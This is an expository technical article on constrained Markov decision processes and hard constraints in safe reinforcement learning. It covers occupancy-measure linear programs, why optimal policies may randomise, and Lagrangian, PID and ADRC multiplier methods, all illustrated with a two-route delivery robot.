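# Constrained Markov decision processes and hard constraints in reinforcement learning

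## Constrained Markov decision processes and what counts as a hard constraint

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to earn reward and must keep one or more costs within fixed limits. Operations researchers developed it for engineering problems such as managing queues, where throughput should be high but delays must stay low. It is now the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward while obeying safety rules. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists typical rules: a robot arm must stay under its torque limit, a car must keep its distance from other vehicles, and a drug dose must stay below a maximum. Breaking some of these rules even once does lasting damage, and much of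 the research concerns whether a model that limits average cost can also express a rule that must never be broken.

### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$. For a delivery robot, the states might be positions in a warehouse, the actions its possible moves, and the reward points for each parcel delivered.

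A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all of the probability on one action per state, while a randomised policy spreads it over several. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, and later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. The value of a policy is its average return,

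$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own random choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J$, and in a finite MDP some deterministic policy always attains it.

### Costs and limits

The standard account of the constrained problem comes from Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, whose controller minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others. Safe reinforcement learning uses the same structure with a reward in place of the main cost. The designer adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, a non-negative number for each undesired event, and a cost limit $d$. Averaging the discounted costs as above gives an expected cost $J_c(\pi)$, and the problem becomes

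$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

With several rules, each has its own cost and its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is feasible.

In a CMDP, the designer states the cost limit directly. The designer could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but would then have to choose the weight. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weight that looks reasonable does not guarantee that the resulting policy will respect the limit.

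In the two-route example, a robot makes one trip per episode (one complete run of the task) and takes either a short or a long route. The short route earns a reward of 10 but has a 0.1 probability of a collision, which has a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and never leads to a collision. The robot keeps its reward even if it collides, and discounting has no effect because the robot makes only one decision per episode. The expected cost is therefore 0.1 for the short route and 0 for the long route. The cost limit in this example is 0.05.

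### The linear program over occupancy measures

The unknown in a CMDP is a policy, and $J$ is awkward as a function of the policy, because the chance of reaching a distant state multiplies together the action probabilities of all the steps before it. The way round this is a change of variables. Altman had already used it in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994), and the 1999 book builds its theory on it. The new unknown is how often the agent is in each state taking each action. The occupancy measure

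$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$. Return and cost are now plain weighted sums, $J = \sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and $J_c = \sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both of them linear in $x$.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits have to balance. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, then for every state

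$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, x(s',a').$$

The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts the runs that begin there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, which come one step later and so carry one more factor of $\gamma$. Maximising $\sum x\,r$ over all $x \ge 0$ that satisfy these balance equations and the cost limit $\sum x\,c \le d$ is a linear program, for which fast and reliable solvers exist.

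The policy comes back out by division:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

If the robot passes a junction four times per run and turns left on three of those passes, it turns left with probability 0.75. The denominator is zero in states the agent never visits, and the policy can choose any action there. To check that the recovered policy reproduces $x$, we write $x(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\,m(s)$, where $m(s)$ is the total number of visits to $s$, and substitute this into the balance equations. This gives one linear equation per state, and for $\gamma < 1$ the system has exactly one solution. The true visit totals of $\pi$ solve the same system, so they equal $m$.

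Papers scale the occupancy measure differently, which can cause errors. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) includes an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ in the definition, so the entries of $x$ sum to one and $x$ is a probability distribution. The cost limit must then be scaled to $(1-\gamma)d$. Kushwaha and colleagues scale $x$ but leave the limit at $d$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reader who copied their program would allow a hundred times the intended cost. For tasks of fixed length, the discount can be dropped. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate set of variables for each time step, with balance equations that match the visits at each step to the transitions from the previous step.

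The linear program requires transition probabilities known in advance and a table small enough to write down. A grid of 100 by 100 positions with four moves gives 40,000 variables, which is manageable. A robot whose state consists of twenty joint angles, with only ten settings each, has $10^{20}$ states, too many to list in a table. Problems this large need learning algorithms, for which the linear program serves mainly to define the correct answer.

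### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In the two-route example, the program has two variables, the share $p$ of episodes on the short route and the share $1-p$ on the long one. It maximises $10p + 6(1-p)$ subject to $0.1p \le 0.05$. The solution is $p = 0.5$, with an average reward of 8. Of the two deterministic policies, always taking the short route has twice the permitted cost, and always taking the long route has no cost but an average reward of only 6. For any limit $d$ between 0 and 0.1, the solution is $p = 10d$, with reward $6 + 40d$, so the robot always takes the long route when $d = 0$.

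The coin flip has a geometric explanation. The tables $x$ that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP needs no randomising. A cost limit cuts across the polytope and can create new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy mixes the two policies at the edge's ends. In the two-route example, the polytope is a line segment between "always short" and "always long", and a limit of 0.05 cuts it in the middle.

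The number of constraints limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. A counting argument shows roughly why this holds for a finite problem. A corner of a linear program has no more non-zero variables than the program has rows, and here there is one row per state and one per constraint. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one action, so at most $M$ actions are left over. A single constraint can be enough to force randomising, as the two-route example confirms, although Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomising only for problems with several. Feinberg and Shwartz also found optimal policies that stop randomising after some step, whereas a fixed randomised policy may randomise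 again whenever the agent returns to the same state, throughout the run.

Limits on expected cost can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most methods for ordinary MDPs rely. The principle says that from any point onwards, the rest of an optimal plan is itself the best plan from that point. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that with constraints on expected visit frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. In the two-route example, suppose that roadworks close the short route on half of all mornings. The robot can now take the short route every morning it is open and still meet the limit, since $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. But on an open morning its collision risk is 0.1, twice the limit, which is allowed only because it runs no risk on other mornings. If the robot planned afresh on that open morning with a limit of 0.05,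 it would toss the coin instead. The paper found no such problem with constraints on what happens along each individual run.

Designers may not want a robot to make safety decisions at random, but requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) reports that finding the best deterministic policy under a single constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. With two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets the limits is NP-hard.

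### Three kinds of constraint

The limit on $J_c$ is an expected-cost constraint. It restricts an average over many runs, and single runs may exceed it. For a safety rule it is often more natural to ask whether a violation happens at all, where a violation is any step with positive cost. A probabilistic constraint limits the chance that a run contains one:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\exists t:\ c(s_t,a_t) > 0) \le \delta.$$

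A hard constraint requires the chance of a violation to be zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets this as the aim of safety-critical learning and contrasts it with soft constraints, which allow some wear or battery use, for example, as long as the average stays low.

A hard constraint implies the other two. If violations have probability zero, the total cost is zero with probability one, so the policy satisfies the other two constraints for every limit $d \ge 0$ and every $\delta \ge 0$.

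If every violation costs exactly 1 and costs are not discounted, a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step (Boole's inequality), and that sum is the expected cost, so a limit of $d$ keeps the violation probability at or below $d$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi et al., 2024) uses this argument to show that an undiscounted expected-cost limit is a conservative substitute for a probabilistic one. The argument fails when costs are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step still satisfies a limit of 0.05. Whether a discounted cost limit can be read as a failure probability therefore depends on the length of the runs.

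Limiting the probability of a violation also does not limit the expected cost. A policy that has no collisions in 99% of runs and a thousand in each of the others satisfies $\delta = 0.01$ but has an expected cost of 10. One way to make the two constraints equivalent is to add a bit to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and to count only the first violation as a cost. The undiscounted expected cost then equals the violation probability, and the linear program can handle it for runs of fixed length. In the two-route example, the robot can collide at most once per episode, so the two constraints are already equivalent, and a limit of 0.05 on either lets it take the short route half the time.

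Other formulations limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes. For the robot that tosses a coin, 5% of episodes end in a collision, so the average cost in the worst 10% is 0.5, ten times the overall average. Still others express the constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always avoid this area unless the gate is open", and enlarge the state to record how much of the rule the agent has fulfilled.

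A designer may also want every run to stay within a budget with probability one, for instance at most three units of damage per trip. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a budget into a rule for each step. They add the remaining budget $\eta$ to the state, starting at the full allowance. After a step with cost $c$ it becomes $(\eta - c)/\gamma$, or $\eta - c$ without discounting. Because costs are non-negative, a negative $\eta$ can never recover, so the total stays within the allowance exactly when $\eta$ never falls below zero. Tracking $\eta$ enlarges the state space and makes the computation harder. McMahan reports that, for every type of constraint other than expected cost, the general problem stays NP-hard even when the policy may randomise. His polynomial-time algorithm avoids this difficulty by exceeding the limits by a small $\epsilon$. The difficulty comes from having to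 keep a running total, which the agent needs only when the budget is above zero.

### A limit of exactly zero

When costs are non-negative, limiting expected cost to zero is equivalent to imposing a hard constraint. Wagner and colleagues rely on one direction of this equivalence, that a policy with zero expected cost never violates the constraint.

Suppose $J_c(\pi) = 0$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$. Since the costs are non-negative, we can exchange expectation and sum to get $\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] = 0$. Every term in this sum is non-negative, so every term must be zero, and since $\gamma^t > 0$, the expected cost at each step is zero. A non-negative random variable with mean zero is zero with probability one, so the probability of a violation at each step is zero. Because there are countably many steps, the probability that a violation ever occurs is also zero. Conversely,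 if violations have probability zero, then the total discounted cost of a run is zero with probability one, so its expectation $J_c(\pi)$ is zero.

The proof requires costs to be non-negative. If each collision had a cost of 1 and each careful stop a cost of −1, the two would cancel, and a policy could meet a limit of zero while colliding regularly.

The equivalence fails at any positive limit $d$. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy with no violations, and suppose that another policy $\pi'$ earns more, at a finite expected cost $k > 0$. A mixed policy can choose between them at the start of each episode, following $\pi'$ with probability $\min(1, d/k)$ and $\pi_0$ otherwise. This mixture stays within the limit and earns more than $\pi_0$, however small $d$ is, so no violation-free policy is optimal. With a limit of 0.001, the robot takes the short route in one episode out of a hundred and collides,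 on average, once in every thousand episodes. Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning nonetheless commonly set positive limits.

Setting the limit to zero also simplifies the linear program. Every term of $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ is non-negative, so the sum can be zero only if $x(s,a) = 0$ wherever $c(s,a) > 0$. The designer can delete those variables, which leaves an ordinary MDP with some actions removed. This MDP again has a deterministic optimal policy, so the robot no longer randomizes at $d = 0$.

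A hard constraint is the easiest case in theory, but in practice it can be impossible to satisfy and is difficult to verify. If the long route carried even a one-in-a-million chance of collision, no policy would satisfy the constraint. It is also hard to confirm from experience that the chance of collision is zero. A robot that takes the short route 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand test episodes without a collision, so a clean test record is only weak evidence that the constraint holds.

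### When the rule must hold, and whether it is the right rule

These definitions describe a finished policy, but a learning agent goes through many policies before it reaches its last. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most theoretical guarantees cover only the final policy, and that keeping the intermediate ones safe is much harder and usually takes extra assumptions, such as a known safe policy to start from. In the two-route example, a robot with no information about the short route can discover its collision rate only by driving it, and a hundred trial trips will cause about ten collisions. The robot can follow the rule "never collide" throughout training only if it can learn that the short route is dangerous without trial and error.

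Whether violations during training matter depends on where the agent trains. Wagner and colleagues assume that it trains in a simulator or a controlled environment, where violations do no harm, so they judge only the deployed policy. A robot that learns on a public road can do harm while it trains. Wachi and colleagues sort existing algorithms by whether they aim for safety during training or only after learning has converged. Most algorithms that limit a cumulative cost aim for safety only after convergence, while those that are meant to guarantee safety during training typically constrain every step.

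The other open matter is the cost function itself. Everything proved above concerns $c$, which is somebody's attempt to write down a rule. Suppose the robot's designers charge a cost whenever the front bumper registers contact. A robot that reverses into people then has an expected cost of zero and satisfies the hard constraint. Conversely, a cost that fires on harmless contact, such as brushing a curtain, can rule out every useful route. This mistake is less alarming but also common enough to plan for. No algorithm for solving CMDPs can detect either error, since the cost function is its only information about what the designers wanted. Kushwaha and colleagues treat the specification of objectives as a separate problem that complements safe reinforcement learning. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes a proof that $J_c = 0$ for a proof that the robot is harmless.

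Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about how to enforce a constraint. Proponents of Lagrangian methods think it is enough to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight whenever the agent exceeds its limit. Critics argue that the objective itself must require zero violations, because an agent that is allowed some violations has every reason to commit them. Advocates of shielding prefer to place a separate component between the agent and its environment to block unsafe actions before they take effect. Researchers in robust planning distrust any single estimate of the transition probabilities, so they require the policy to stay within its limits under the worst plausible model.

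## The view that an adjustable penalty is enough: Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward. During training, they raise the weight while the agent exceeds its cost limit and lower it while the agent stays within the limit. The case for them is strong because, under mild conditions, some weight provably gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem, and searching for that weight adds only a few lines of code to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

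### The Lagrangian and its dual

For a single constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward deducted for each unit of expected cost. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$.

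The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches for a given $\lambda$. It is never below the constrained optimum, because a policy within the limit has $J_c(\pi) - d \le 0$, so the second term never makes $L$ lower than the policy's return. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D(\lambda)$, which gives the tightest of these upper bounds. It has one unknown per constraint, regardless of the number of states, and $D$ is convex because it is a maximum of straight lines in $\lambda$.

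In the two-route example, let $x$ be the share of trips on the short route. Then

$$L = 6 + 0.05\lambda + (4 - 0.1\lambda)\,x.$$

When $\lambda$ is below 40, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is $x = 1$ and $D(\lambda) = 10 - 0.05\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 40, the best choice is $x = 0$ and $D(\lambda) = 6 + 0.05\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 40$, where $D = 8$, the same optimal reward that the linear program gave.

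### Why the two values agree

This agreement is called strong duality. Non-convex optimisation problems often lack it, and a policy's return is not a concave function of its action probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that CMDPs still have it if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The result covers continuous states and actions. When both are finite, strong duality follows from the standard duality theorem for linear programs.

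The proof depends on how the best achievable return, $P(d)$, changes with the cost limit $d$. For any two limits, a weighted average of the occupancy measures of their best policies is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy stays within the averaged limit and earns exactly the averaged return. The best policy for the averaged limit does at least as well, so $P$ is concave.

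A concave function lies on or below each of its tangents. If $\lambda^*$ is the slope of a tangent at $d$, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le P\big(J_c(\pi)\big) \le P(d) + \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le P(d)$, so with the multiplier set to $\lambda^*$, no policy can beat the constrained optimum by exceeding the cost limit. Strict feasibility ensures that $d$ is not at the edge of the achievable range, where the tangent could be vertical and $\lambda^*$ infinite. In the two-route example, $P(d) = 6 + 40d$ for limits up to 0.1, so the slope is again 40.

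The margin by which a policy meets the limit also caps the multiplier. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has margin $\zeta$, then $P(d) \ge L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) = J(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\zeta$, so the multiplier is at most $(P(d) - J(\bar\pi))/\zeta$. The long route has a margin of 0.05 and earns 2 less than the optimum, so the cap is $2/0.05 = 40$, which is the multiplier's exact value here. As the limit tightens towards zero, the margin shrinks and the cap gives less protection.

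Neural networks complicate this a little, because a network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues showed that the resulting gap is proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can match any desired action probabilities. They illustrated it with an agent that must cross a grid by one of two bridges, the shorter of them unsafe. The gap effectively vanished when the maximisation at each step was exact. It grew as they merged grid cells, which made the policy coarser, and at the coarsest setting the agent learned no successful policy. They also concede that commonly used networks often output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, and so cannot represent every distribution. A policy with a single peak of probability, for example, cannot make swerving left and swerving right both more likely than going straight.

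### The primal-dual loop

The algorithm alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of each.
2. Change the policy so as to increase average reward minus $\lambda$ times average cost.
3. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\hat J_c$ is the measured average cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. Then return to step 1.

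Step 3 is gradient descent on $D$. The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $d - J_c$ for the policy that maximises $L$, so descending means adding a multiple of $J_c - d$ to $\lambda$. Paternain and colleagues analysed a version that trains the policy almost to completion in step 2 before each multiplier update, and they bounded the number of multiplier updates needed to bring $D$ close to its minimum. Practical versions usually make only one or a few policy updates between multiplier updates, since training fully for every value of $\lambda$ would be slow.

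Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, follows this pattern with an actor-critic learner. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates future returns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes RCPO as combining the weighted cost with the reward and training one critic on the result. RCPO's convergence proof requires the multiplier $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy, so that $\lambda$ is nearly constant while the policy updates. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

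PPO-Lagrangian applies the same loop to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips its objective to discourage large policy changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost in their implementation, so both estimates remain valid when $\lambda$ jumps and only their weighting changes. A single critic would have to relearn the combination after each jump. They also divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise produce huge policy updates.

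Under typical settings, the penalty rises gradually. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their plain Lagrangian baselines with a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. If an agent's episodes have an average cost of 50, each update in step 3 adds 0.875 to the multiplier.

### What a fixed penalty would have to be

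A designer could skip step 3 and fix a weight $w$ once and for all. In the two-route example the routes tie when $10 - 0.1w = 6$, which gives $w = 40$. Now let $p$ be the collision probability on the short route. The tie comes when $10 - pw = 6$, so

$$w = \frac{4}{p}.$$

If the collision probability $p$ on the short route is one in a hundred, the weight $w$ must exceed 400 to keep the robot away. If $p$ is one in a million, $w$ must exceed four million. No finite weight works for every $p$, because the robot will take the short route whenever $p$ is below $4/w$.

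A very large penalty weight causes its own problems. Suppose the designer sets the weight to four million and the long route turns out to have a collision risk of two in a million. The expected penalty is then 8 and the reward is 6, so the robot does better by staying parked. That may be the right decision under a hard constraint, but few designers who chose the weight because it sounded safely large would have intended it.

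With an adjustable multiplier, the designer doesn't need to know $p$ in advance. If the limit is 0.05 and $p = 0.2$, the loop drives $\lambda$ towards 20 and the robot should take the short route on a quarter of its trips. If $p = 0.01$, the short route is already within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the robot always takes it. The designer specifies a tolerable collision rate, and the loop sets the exchange rate between collisions and parcels accordingly. This advantage explains why the method is a common baseline.

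The loop also adjusts to changes of scale. If the warehouse doubles all its rewards, the correct multiplier doubles too. A fixed weight that was correct before is now half what it should be, while the loop moves the multiplier to the new value. The speed of that adjustment still depends on the scale, so Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. In their test on a simple simulated robot, learning then looked nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

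### Why the loop oscillates

In the original example, the loop drives the multiplier towards 40, but this value does not ensure that the robot keeps to the limit. Below 40, the robot always takes the short route and has twice the permitted collision rate. Above 40, it never takes the short route and gives up reward unnecessarily. At exactly 40, all mixtures have the same value of $L$, including those that break the limit.

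Suppose the robot fully optimises its policy in every round, the cost estimates are exact, and $\alpha = 60$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier rises by 3. After fourteen such rounds, $\lambda$ is 42 and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is now 0.05 below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops back to 39 and the robot returns to the short route, and it keeps alternating between the two for ever.

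Averaged over the rounds, the result is right, with half the trips on the short route, a collision rate approaching 0.05 and an average reward approaching 8. The loop also finds the right proportions for other limits. With $d = 0.02$, the multiplier rises by 4.8 after a short-route round and falls by 1.2 after a long-route round, so the robot takes the short route one round in five. But the robot never holds a policy that a designer would want to keep, and the one it ends up with depends on when training happens to stop.

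### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this defect is inherent in the method. Their example has three locations, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ the agent must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time at $R_1$ and at least a third at $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at $R_0$. Each step spent outside $R_1$ has a cost of 1, and the average cost per step must not exceed 2/3. A separate cost with the same limit applies to $R_2$.

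The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every location. The agent then spends a third of its time in each location, which meets both requirements exactly and leaves as much time as possible for $R_0$.

If weights replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, it returns to $R_0$ at every opportunity and spends half its time there, leaving too little for the other two. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles at the location with that weight and never returns to $R_0$. If one weight equals 1 and the other is smaller, the agent never visits the location with the smaller weight. The only remaining choice is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, but then every step earns 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal.

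Strong duality still holds here. The coin-tossing policy maximises the weighted reward at the correct multiplier, $(1,1)$, but so does a policy that stays at $R_1$ forever. No fixed weights single out the required policy, so a learner cannot identify it even when given the correct weights.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, as the previous section noted, but a CMDP often needs a randomised one. When it does, the weighted problem at $\lambda^*$ must have at least two optimal policies: the randomised one that the designer wants, and a deterministic one that either breaks the limit or earns less than the randomised one. The two-route example is a simple case of this.

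Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, their agent receives a location and a randomly chosen pair of multipliers and learns the best action for that pair. Step 3 happens only in deployment, when the agent acts for a short period, compares the time it spent at each location with the requirement, updates the multipliers and applies its policy again with the new values. Each multiplier is a running record of how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the shortfall at $R_1$ grows large enough, the agent goes there and stays until it has made up the time.

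They proved that under this scheme the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one. They also proved that the average reward comes within $\alpha B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can differ from its requirement. The proof again assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists. In a larger test, an agent moving on a plane had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

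The ordinary primal-dual loop also meets the requirements on average if it never stops learning, but it responds slowly. In the reported run on the three-location problem, the multiplier for $R_1$ crossed 1 after about 382,000 batches of experience, but the policy changed only at about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn an earlier behaviour. An agent that receives the multiplier as an input can switch behaviour immediately.

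The guarantee "with probability one" applies to the long-run average, so it is not a hard constraint. If the delivery robot uses this scheme and updates the multiplier after every trip, a collision raises the multiplier by $0.95\alpha$ and a clean trip lowers it by $0.05\alpha$, so it takes nineteen clean trips to offset each collision. Over the years, the robot's collision rate will almost surely settle at or below 5%, but whenever the multiplier is below 40, the robot takes the short route, with a 10% chance of hitting someone. This behavior is sensible for monitoring, where lost time can be made up, but not for collisions, which can't be undone. The robot must also detect its collisions while deployed, or the multiplier will fall when it should rise.

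### The average policy and the final policy

Theorists had long known how to get a correct answer from an oscillating loop by keeping every policy it produces and picking one at random at deployment. Standard results guarantee that after enough iterations this mixture policy's lost reward and excess cost are both below any chosen $\epsilon$. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this requires storing every policy and that the guarantee covers only the average over the random pick, so the chosen policy may exceed the limit by a wide margin. In the two-route example, the mixture consists of "always short" and "always long", so half the fleet would have a collision rate of 0.1. Most users ignore the mixture and deploy the final policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

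Proofs about the final policy, or last iterate, need some way of breaking the tie at $\lambda^*$. Lu and colleagues add a small bonus, $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy for each $\lambda$ is then unique. In the two-route example the share of trips on the short route becomes

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0.1\lambda)/\tau}},$$

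which slides smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as $\lambda$ passes 40. Every mixture now has its own multiplier. For a limit of 0.02 the robot needs $x = 0.2$, and the formula gives $\lambda \approx 40 + 13.9\tau$. A small $\tau$ keeps the reward close to the true optimum but makes the slope at 40 steep, so the multiplier has to move in small steps.

The algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier once per iteration, and also shrinks the multiplier slightly. At the end it holds the multiplier fixed and improves the policy for a few more iterations. With a well-prepared starting policy, the final policy comes within order $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward and of the limits after about $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by about eleven. Solving the inner problem accurately before each multiplier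 update reduces the rate to $1/\epsilon^2$, but makes the algorithm more cumbersome. On a two-armed bandit, a single-decision problem much like the two-route example, an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating while this one settled at zero violation.

Earlier work had proved convergence for the final policy under narrower conditions. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proved it for a regularised loop on tasks of fixed length, at a rate that Lu and colleagues give as $1/\epsilon^{10}$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) claims much faster, linear convergence, but Lu and colleagues object that the constants in that rate may be unbounded and that the result handles only one constraint.

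Lagrangian methods can now deliver a usable final policy, at least for problems small enough to tabulate or with suitable linear features. The main results assume exact evaluation of each policy, and they still allow the policy to violate the constraint by an amount of order $\epsilon$. If the limit is positive, a designer can compensate by aiming slightly below it.

### Controlling the multiplier

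Other researchers kept the original objective and changed step 3, the multiplier update. Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard update is what engineers call integral control. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it stays high after the cost has come down and is still low when the cost begins to rise again.

The two-route example shows why a running total alone fails to settle. Let the robot adjust $x$ gradually, at a rate equal to the slope of $L$, so that $\dot x = 4 - 0.1\lambda$, and let $\dot\lambda = \alpha(0.1x - 0.05)$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

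$$\ddot x = -0.01\,\alpha\,(x - 0.5).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. As long as $x$ stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around the correct value of 0.5 indefinitely. If the multiplier also includes a term $K_P(0.1x - 0.05)$, proportional to the current violation, the equation gains the term $-0.01K_P\,\dot x$, which acts as friction, and the oscillations die out. Stooke and colleagues derived the general form of this result, in which the proportional term always adds damping or leaves it unchanged.

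Their full rule is a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_c - d$ is the current violation and $I$ is the running total of violations, which is kept at or above zero. The derivative term $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell, so the penalty can increase before the agent reaches its limit. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ recovers the ordinary loop.

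They tested it on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. The plain method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. On a four-legged robot with twelve joints, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at every cost limit from 50 to 200. A larger integral gain also removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In four environments, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for all integral gains below 0.1, above which the integral term dominated.

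*Saute RL* (2022) reports less encouraging results. It found no significant difference between PID and a plain Lagrangian version of TRPO, a relative of PPO that explicitly limits the size of each policy update, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the plain multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 with the plain multiplier. PID control damps swings in the average cost, and there is no reason to expect that to reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

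Zhang and colleagues proposed a successor in January 2026, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Instead of pushing the cost to its limit at once, the controller follows a target that starts at the agent's current cost and descends smoothly to $d$. It also estimates how much of the recent movement in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, such as noise and the agent's own learning, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel them. The PID rule is a special case. On RacecarGoal, a simulated race car that must reach goals past hazards, they report these violation rates during training, in per cent:

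| Learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
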